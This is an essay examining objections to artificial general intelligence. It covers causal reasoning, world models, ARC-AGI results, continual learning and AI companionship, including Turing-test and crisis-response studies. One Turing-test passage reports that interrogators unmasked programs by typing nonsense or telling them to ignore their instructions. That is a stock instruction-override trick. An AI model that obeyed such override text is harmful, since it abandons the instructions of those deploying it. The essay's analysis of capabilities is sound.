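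Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients recover in both the group that gets the drug and the group that doesn't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and stop the other half from recovering. A patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case but not in the second. No trial of this kind could distinguish these cases, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

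Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that such cases are the rule. For almost every system of causes, data from a lower level leave questions at the higher levels open. But this applies to data alone, and assumptions about what causes what can fill the gap. In this invented example, nobody ran an experiment, and doctors mostly gave the drug to the sicker patients:

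| | Took the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases that recovered | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Severe cases that recovered | 20 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| All who recovered | 58% | 72% |

The drug looks harmful overall, although it helps in both groups. If severity is the only thing that affected both treatment and recovery, we can average the two groups' recovery rates, weighted by group size. Half of the 100 patients were mild cases, so (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70% would recover if everyone took the drug, and 60% if nobody did. But we can't tell from the numbers that severity came before the drug. If the drug had made the cases severe, this calculation would be wrong. Somebody has to supply the order of events, and Pearl complained in 2018 that learning machines had no way to represent such information.

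### When the text reports experiments

Pearl has since changed his mind about part of this. In an interview after the release of ChatGPT (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*), he said he had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information. One sentence reporting that somebody forced X on and Y stayed off can rule out model A, and the internet holds millions of such sentences in trial reports, repair manuals and recipe reviews. In Pearl's words, the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore" for text, although they still hold for a system that learns only from passive recordings of events.

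Judea Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his own book. A captain signals two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? After some prompting, ChatGPT gave what Pearl considered an A+ answer, that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

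CLadder, a set of about 10,000 causal questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, tests this better than a famous puzzle does. Each question states the causes and the relevant probabilities, and some use made-up words so that a model can't rely on what it has read. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% when the prompt guided it through the formal steps, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits Pearl's suspicion about the models of 2023. It's weak evidence about models that now prove theorems, since CLadder questions can be answered by calculation once the causes are given. In August 2026, *The Illusion of What If* was still examining how the counterfactual reasoning of language models breaks down.

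A system that acts can collect its own second-level data. In the example of the lights, it could force X on ten times. If Y came on every time, model B would be a very poor explanation, because under that model the chance of this result is 1 in 1,024. Pearl puts reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because, he argues, a chess program learns which moves work but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried. That seems too harsh, since chess networks choose sensible moves in positions that no one has ever played, so they carry over what they learned from other moves. His point is stronger when an untried action is unlike any tried one, such as banning cigarettes for the first time.

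Coding agents routinely do experiments of this kind by changing a line of a program and running it again. Another of Bender and Koller's examples was a model that had read all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but had never seen what any program does. They thought it ridiculous to expect such a model to run a program. Developers now reward models for code that works, so these models do get the data that the imagined model lacked, though running code doesn't teach them about physical objects such as rope.

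*ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. This is closer to a scientist's work than answering questions about evidence others have gathered.

### World models

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including how an action will affect it. LeCun argues that human-level intelligence needs one because planning means comparing the likely results of different actions. He also argues that predicting text is a poor way to get one, and often compares the text used to train language models with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives perhaps 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in total. This is as much as the text used to train the largest language models. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since most of what the eyes receive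 is repetitive and people born blind think as well as anyone else.

LeCun also thinks that a model should not try to predict every detail. No one can foresee how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and a driver doesn't need to. In his design, the network learns to summarize each scene, leaving out unpredictable details, and predicts the next summary.

Mathematical results support him on the need for a world model. Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions through a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals over many steps, and a way to extract the model from the agent's choices. For example, if a door opens on 70% of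 pushes, a researcher can offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 pushes, that the door opens more than 20 times or that it opens at most 20 times. A competent agent will choose the first. As the researcher raises the number, the agent will switch to the second goal at around 70, which reveals the probability it has learned.

The theorem doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate result, which can behave perfectly without such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose some of their actions at random, and to settings that the agent can only partly observe.

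These theorems support LeCun's claim that language models can't be generally capable if they have no world model. But they also imply that if an agent built on a language model turns out to be generally capable, it must have a world model, even though nobody designed one. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer LeCun's design, and the dispute depends on what trained networks contain and can do.

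Researchers have built several kinds of world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025), based on LeCun's design, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and successfully pick up and place unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) turns a written description into a scene that a person can walk around in for a few minutes. LeCun left Meta to found a company devoted to world models. By October 2026, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers applied the term to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, so people who agree that AI needs "a world model" may want different things.

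### What networks represent internally

The best-known evidence that a network can form a world model from sequences of symbols comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but it chose an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. A probe, a small separate network trained to read the first network's internal numbers, identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%. When Li and colleagues altered those numbers to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to make predictions.

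In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models of different designs and again found internal features that matched the board. The same year, Anthropic's researchers found similar internal representations in a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

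*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) looked for the link between words and surroundings in networks trained on scenes with conversation. A horse in the scene and the spoken word "horse" had different symbols. The networks learned to use the scene symbol to predict the word, through a mechanism in their middle layers. Harnad would object that the scene was itself made of symbols, though the study found the same pattern with pictures.

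Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the best evidence against the view that a model that predicts sequences well must have learned the structure of the world behind them. In 2024 they trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets. In 2025 they trained another transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law of gravity that fitted its answers was nonsense and varied from one set of stars to another. A network they trained on moves in the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves.

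These findings are compatible because a network learns as much about the world as its training rewards. Predicting legal Othello moves requires knowing nearly the whole board, but predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's law. Astronomers before Newton also predicted the planets' positions fairly well with the wrong theory. This is a concern for anyone hoping to reach human-level ability, because a test drawn from the training distribution can't distinguish a patchwork of heuristics from a proper model. The difference appears only when conditions change, such as when a street closes and a network trained on driving routes has to find a detour.

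### Pictures, video and robots

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text joined to other data, such as photographs. Most leading models now train on images paired with text, so the strong claim doesn't apply to them. But a model trained on images of objects can still be poor at predicting how they behave. Tenenbaum cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues in which models that took both images and text could name the colors of the blocks in a tower but judged poorly whether the tower would fall. An older program that rebuilt the scene in three dimensions and simulated the next few moments closely matched people's judgments. It wasn't trained on the task, but people had written its physics.

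Video shows movement, but a network trained on it can also learn separate cases instead of a general rule. Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance trained video generators on simulated balls that obeyed simple physical laws. The generated motion was almost perfect for speeds in the training range. When the researchers left the middle speeds out of the training videos and then requested a ball moving at one of those speeds, its speed drifted towards one that was in the training videos.

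Robots are the most direct test of whether a model can handle the physical world, and training on text helps them. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on robot demonstrations together with images and text from the web. In situations missing from the demonstrations, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes that a person would not. Robots are still far from doing the work of a plumber or a nurse, who has to cope with whatever the next house contains.

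Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether it includes physical tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" excludes them, so a system could reach its top level without being able to fold a towel. If physical tasks count, the main obstacle is data. Developers could collect trillions of words that people had already written, but robots have to gather experience in real time, with people there to pick up dropped objects. Learned simulators such as Genie 3 might let robots practice at lower cost, if they accurately simulate the objects a robot will touch.

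## New kinds of problem and learning after training

People can work out new things on the spot, which is partly why a plumber can cope with an unfamiliar house. Many critics grant that trained systems are skilled but say they adapt poorly to anything they have not encountered. In 2019, Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining skill, made this claim testable with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

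### The ARC puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids contain wandering green lines on a black background, and the second grids are the same except that every black area completely surrounded by green has turned yellow. Most people see the rule almost at once. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing past answers is little help.

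Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles and has released two further versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the grids but used rules that combine several ideas or depend on context, and left out puzzles that a computer could solve by trying many simple rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person playing for the first time.

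| Version | Early machine score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, the best entry in a 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | under 5% at release | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.51% at release | 100% |

According to the latest figures in ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% in early July to 99.95% at the start of September.

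ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of all three versions of ARC-AGI is about groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 test, and between them they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them solved. The average tester got about 60% right, so the best models are now well ahead of a typical person on that version.

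### How machines came to solve them

For about five years, ARC seemed to prove Chollet right. Language models grew enormously, yet GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the original puzzles in 2024. Three methods then raised scores.

One approach is to train the network at test time. A program makes altered copies of the puzzle's two or three example pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colors, which leaves the rule intact. It trains the network briefly on these copies, answers the puzzle and then restores the old weights. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT reported in 2024 that this made a language model with 8 billion weights up to six times as accurate. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose that year from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024).

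A program-search system instead writes many small programs, runs each on the example grids and keeps those that reproduce the second grid exactly. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, did this without a neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined their program with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53%. The 2025 winner had scored 24% by itself, at a cost that ARC Prize put at $0.20 a puzzle.

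The third method is longer reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

By 2026 the ability had spread beyond the large companies. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, using open models without internet access. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard with only 76 million weights, about the size of the chess network of Monroe and colleagues. It was trained from scratch, so at least some of this skill does not come from training on internet text.

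### Learning an unfamiliar game

Machines used to learn video games far more slowly than people. In 2015 DeepMind trained a network to play dozens of Atari games, many of them at least as well as a professional games tester. It needed about 38 days of play on each game, while the tester had two hours of practice. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero could match human scores on a typical Atari game after two hours of play, although it also practiced extensively in simulation, using a model of the game it had learned.

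ARC-AGI-3 compares people and machines directly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

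Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaint that the adapter is proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use. But other companies have adapters for their own models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with one. The human players remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up. According to Faisal, the best score in that set-up is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

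A model can do much better with the same weights when people organise its work differently. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built scaffolding that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this scaffolding and 95.35% with it. The second score is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result. Even so, most of the ability that had seemed to be missing was already in the network.

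The experiments also qualify Pearl's doubt that a learner could infer much about actions it has not tried. A model that plans with its own program of a game predicts the results of untried moves, usually well enough to win.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so his criterion predates these results, though defenders of AI may feel that the goalposts keep moving. Such tasks are getting harder to devise, since ARC-AGI-1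 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months.

A better reason for caution is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes within a game, while Chollet's own formula also counts prior knowledge against a system. Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read, and perhaps on similar games. People also bring a lifetime of experience, though much less of it involves writing programs. The result is strong evidence that a trained system can adapt quickly to a new problem with stable rules and prompt feedback, but weaker evidence about problems that lack them.

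### Analogies in a strange alphabet

Another test of adaptation is whether a solver can apply an idea from familiar material to unfamiliar material. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, 2024) used puzzles such as "if *a b* changes to *a c*, what does *g h* change to?" The expected answer is *g i*, because the last letter moves forward one place. They also set the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up "alphabet" of keyboard symbols, always showing the full list in order. If the list begins @ % ! ^ #, and "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "! ^" should change to "! #".

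The participants were 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, which took the test about 55 times each with slightly different items.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

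The children did no worse with symbols they had never seen in an order, while every model did much worse. The models could still repeat a symbol correctly in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the order, but they failed mostly when they had to step backwards or two places forwards. Stevenson says in the University of Amsterdam's account of the study that even young children understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that the models lack this abstract insight.

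Webb (2025) defends the models against similar results with shuffled alphabets. GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code that numbered the letters, which suggests that it understood the analogy but was bad at counting along an unfamiliar list. Stevenson and colleagues tested this by asking for the next or previous symbol. Claude 3.5 did about as well on this task in all three alphabets, yet it still got worse at the analogies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that GPT models mostly knew which letter came next in an invented alphabet. Difficulty with counting therefore explains some of the failure but probably not all of it.

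A more serious limitation is that the models could write at most ten fragments of text per answer. This left them no room to write out intermediate steps, which allow a language model to do calculations too long for its layers, while children could take their time. The experiment therefore shows only that the models of 2024 could not solve these puzzles without writing out the steps.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the models of 2026. A model that invents its own notation for an unknown game can probably now count along a list of symbols, but newer tests of analogy give mixed results. In *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), solvers had to apply ideas from physical objects and events to grid puzzles, and people were still clearly ahead of a range of models. In another study, 35 models and 75 people had to find a connection between two unrelated things, such as a blue whale and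 a mattress, and invent something from it. The models succeeded at analogies 53% of the time and the people 33%, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale supera l'uomo in creatività* (2026). Three algorithms judged the answers, and their unanimous verdicts matched those of human judges in only three-quarters of cases. About one in five of the models' inventions also closely resembled what another model had produced from the same material.

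### Easy questions that models get wrong

Models that score highly on hard tests can still fail at seemingly simple skills, such as seeing what is in a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that people solve by intuition. About 53% were failures to see what was in the picture, 41% were failures to infer something it did not show, such as a person's motives, and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested 21 basic visual skills. The best score for reading the content of text in images was 45.3%. On 61.8% of the counting items, all eight models in the main comparison failed all three of their attempts, though this figure was calculated before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison.

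These results are consistent with those on ARC-AGI-3 because its games hardly test sight. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model receives each screen as a grid of color numbers, whereas a human player sees a picture. So Astra's speed at learning a game's rules is no evidence that it could learn as fast from a camera.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is her son. A model that has read this many times may answer "the surgeon is his mother" even when the story has been changed to say that the surgeon is his father. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini and McGregor (2026) gave people and models genuine riddles and altered ones that needed only a literal reading. The models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the altered ones. The models' results are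 what one would expect from a system that recalls the answer to a familiar riddle when it is given a similar one.

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects more broadly that tests such as ARC reward a system for behaving like a person. His own test measures how well a system compresses data and predicts what follows. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that models did badly as the problems became more complex and that some newer models did worse than their predecessors. A poor score does not put a model below human level, because he is testing for flawless abstraction, which he says people also lack.

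### What a model keeps

A person who has solved the puzzle with the green lines may still remember the trick next year. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so Astra's network is the same at the end of a game as at the start. Whatever it learned about the game is in its context, the text the model reads each time it produces the next fragment, and is lost when that context is cleared.

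Learning within the context can still be powerful. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports on letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long. With these settings and the same weights, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

To keep information for longer, a developer can have the model save notes in files and search them later. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the contest's 2026 paper prize, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. Notes like these can store facts and plans well, but the model has to recognise that a note is relevant before it looks for it, as Maria had to think of the broken lift. Notes are also poor at storing the kind of know-how that Dreyfus described.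 A page of chess advice would not give a weak network the judgement that another gained from millions of games.

The obvious alternative is to keep training the weights, but this can erase earlier skills. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number and then to add two. After a little training on adding two, it had lost almost all its ability to add one. They called the effect catastrophic interference, now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

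A network with two weights is enough to show why this forgetting happens. Suppose its output is w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. It must now learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w<sub>1</sub> affects this output, so training raises w<sub>1</sub> to 3 and leaves w<sub>2</sub> unchanged. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the correct output for both inputs, but training did not find them because it used only the new example and so did not penalise the error on the old one.

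Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents forgetting, and developers do this when they train a new version of a model. But it is expensive for a large model and far too slow for learning something a user mentioned this morning. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed estimating which weights matter most to earlier skills and making those harder to change. This reduces forgetting, but the network becomes less able to learn as more of its weights become hard to change.

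Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, besides forgetting, ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn at all. They trained one on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units kept the network able to learn, which supports Sutton's view that the obstacle is the usual training methods rather than learning itself.

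Faisal attributes part of the progress in the 2026 ARC contest to systems that adapt at test time. In the kind of practice that Akyürek and colleagues used, the program discards its new weights after each puzzle, which avoids forgetting but also means that it carries nothing over to the next puzzle. SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented in 2025, keeps its new weights. When it reads a new passage, it writes its own study notes and trains on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without looking at it, compared with 33.5% for a model that had trained on the passage alone. As SEAL studied more passages, it got steadily worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

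## Whether companionship is a narrow task

Forgetting is a serious fault in a system meant to do everything people do, but defenders of AI companions can argue that companionship is a narrower task. A companion system is software or a robot that developers build, or that someone regularly uses, to give a person company through conversation. It doesn't have to prove theorems, run a laboratory or fold towels, which are abilities few people look for in a friend. On this view, objections about *general* intelligence don't apply to a system that only has to be good to talk to.

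Early chatbots lend this defence some support. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966, simulated a psychotherapist. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), it worked by matching patterns and filling in templates. One rule might turn any sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", so "I am worried about my sister" would become "How long have you been worried about your sister?" When no rule matched, it could reply "Please go on". ELIZA had no model of sisters or worry, yet some users attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

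ELIZA was convincing largely because it played a therapist, who can answer a statement with a question and need not show any knowledge of the world. PARRY, from 1972, imitated a patient with schizophrenia, so an odd reply would seem in character. Both roles made conversation a narrower task because they required few of the abilities it normally takes.

Ordinary companionship is a broad task. A lonely person may want to talk about soup, a tax letter and whether God exists in one evening, and, unlike in chess, it is far from obvious what would count as success.

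### Language as an open-ended ability

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to language, reasoning and perception as well as to human thought as a whole. They argue that each of these abilities is human-level on its own, because it covers every subject and a range of situations that is unlimited in principle. They also include communication in a list of abilities that nobody knows how to build. If they are right, building an artificial companion is no easier than building a human-level mind.

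They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could feasibly model each ability well and feasibly join the models, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this shows only that both steps can't be feasible together. If only the joining were infeasible, engineers could still make a good conversationalist that lacked the rest of a mind. The case against companions therefore depends on the claim that language by itself can't feasibly be modelled well.

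Van Rooij and colleagues are right that conversation has no fixed boundary, but that doesn't settle whether their objection, or any other, applies to it. An objection carries over to a task only if its premises are still true when "all human behaviour" is replaced with the situations that come up in the task, and "human-like" with the task's own measure of success. For example, Deep Blue's inability to diagnose an illness is a good reason to deny that it had general intelligence, but it would be an objection to Deep Blue's chess only if chess players had to diagnose illnesses.

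### Applying the test

The intractability proof has no separate result for conversation, but the strings in its formal problem could stand for conversations, and the right answers for comforting replies, without any change to the proof. If the theorem held as van Rooij and colleagues state it, it would therefore apply to conversation too. If Guerzhoy is right that the proof covers only learners that must cope with arbitrary distributions, it does not settle whether learning conversation, or human behaviour as a whole, is intractable.

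Of the arguments against all computer programs, the one from Gödel's theorem does not count against a machine companion, because nearly all human friends also fail to recognise some truths of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems is a stronger objection, since they apply it directly to conversation. Rapaport reports that they consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. His response that an imperfect model may be good enough suits conversation well, because there are usually many good replies to a remark and a companion needs to find only one.

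For companionship, the objection about data applies to data about the user, since a developer can start from a language model already trained on trillions of words. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released records of ten people's conversations with an AI companion, ranging from 115 messages over 36 days to 12,627 over 115 days. A developer cannot buy more data about the person with the shortest record. People face the same shortage when they meet a stranger, and they get by on what they already know about people in general. Whether a machine can do so too depends on its inductive bias, and there is some evidence against it. When Behnam and colleagues had AI systems describe each user from the record, the systems picked up much of what was there but added things the person had never revealed. In one of their illustrations, a companion congratulates a user on a job that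 the user was unsure about.

The argument about recombination applies partly to companionship. A companion needs to be able to recombine familiar ideas, since nearly every message does so in some new way. But the argument about long reasoning also relied on one mistake ruining the result, as a wrong move does in the Tower of Hanoi. In conversation, a listener who hears something muddled can ask for clarification.

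The importance of missing reference is harder to judge. Much conversation is about absent things that one speaker knows only by hearsay, and there a text-only companion is no worse off than a pen friend. It does worse when the conversation depends on having done something. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a language model tried to pass as a rock climber. It had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A text-only companion also can't see when the user has been crying.

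The objection about new situations applies to companionship almost in full. People's troubles lack the stable rules and prompt feedback of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and a companion that gives bad advice about a quarrel may never learn how the quarrel ended. Memory over months matters even more for companionship than for many tests of general ability, because a model can read an olympiad problem in seconds and never need it again.

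| Objection | What would have to be true of companionship | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Intractability | No fast learner can cope with the conversations people have | Unproved, as for human behaviour in general |
| Non-computability | Companions must recognise every truth of arithmetic, or predict how a conversation will go | The first is false and the second doubtful |
| Data needs | Nobody can get enough examples | False for language, often true for the individual user |
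| Recombination | Talk needs new combinations, and one slip ruins it | New combinations yes, ruin seldom |
| Missing reference | Good replies need contact with the things discussed | Sometimes, especially for bodily experience and the user's surroundings |
| New situations | Users raise problems unlike the training data, with little feedback | True |
| Memory over months | The system must use what the user said long ago | True if success means knowing the person |

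### One conversation, four measures of success

Several of these answers depend on what counts as success. Suppose Ruth, who is 74, tells her companion that she has made too much soup again. Her husband died in March, and she told the companion at the time. After a few messages about leeks, she writes that there isn't much point in cooking now, or in anything really.

If the measure is passing as human for five minutes, a good answer to the remark about soup might be "lol same, leftovers till friday". In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 of these games with 284 students and paid online participants, then 396 fifteen-minute games. Random guessing would mistake the program for the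 person half the time.

| Program | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It narrowed the task much as ELIZA's therapist role had. Without it, GPT-4.5 did worse than chance. Ruth might not find this character very comforting.

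GPT-4.5 could beat real people because the test measures how well a partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the results are mainly about small talk between strangers, which is roughly what a first conversation with a companion involves. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the program. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Climbing may be different because less has been written about how it feels. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions. This fits the idea that models are weakest outside their training distribution,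 though skilled interrogators may just be more likely to try such tricks.

Longer tests have not restored the interrogators' advantage. Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. In games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, each of 36 judges questioned a person and the model and compared their answers. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right. But the typical game had only five questions, so the judges had little conversation to go on despite the long sessions. With so few judges, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

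In speech, by contrast, judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) took real English speakers for human 87% of the time and the best speech system 38% of the time. Ruth might well notice the difference on the telephone, but she knows that her companion is a program. A program that honestly said so when asked would fail a Turing test at once. Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for companionship.

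**Being found comforting.** Ruth judges whether a reply is comforting. She would probably prefer "It's hard to get used to cooking for one" to the joke about leftovers, and the system only has to connect the soup with Daniel's death to say it. Even this small use of memory may not affect how much people like a companion overall. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people talked to an AI diary companion for four months. Each session used one of seven memory set-ups, chosen at random, ranging from a summary of past conversations to the full record. Accuracy on standard memory tests rose from 19.7% with the summary to 70.1% with the full record, but users' ratings of the sessions hardly changed.

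The result shows a problem with training on ratings. A developer who rewarded the system for high ratings would have had little reason to improve its memory beyond the summary, though users might have badly missed that extra memory in a particular week. The result doesn't show that people are content with a companion that remembers nothing, since every set-up included the summary. A very simple program is also most likely to score well on comfort, as ELIZA's users showed. A warm reply about soup could please Ruth without answering her last remark.

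**Giving sound help in a crisis.** When Ruth says there isn't much point in anything, she may be tired, or she may be thinking of suicide. Sound help means asking her plainly whether she is thinking of suicide and, if she is, helping her reach a crisis service or someone who can be with her. This measure is the clearest of the four because clinicians can write down in advance what a good response includes. *DistressBench* (2026) does this for 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors, and tests 25 leading models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one action the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right service. Models scored 74.2% when answering a single message and 68.5% over several turns, which is closer to Ruth's case.

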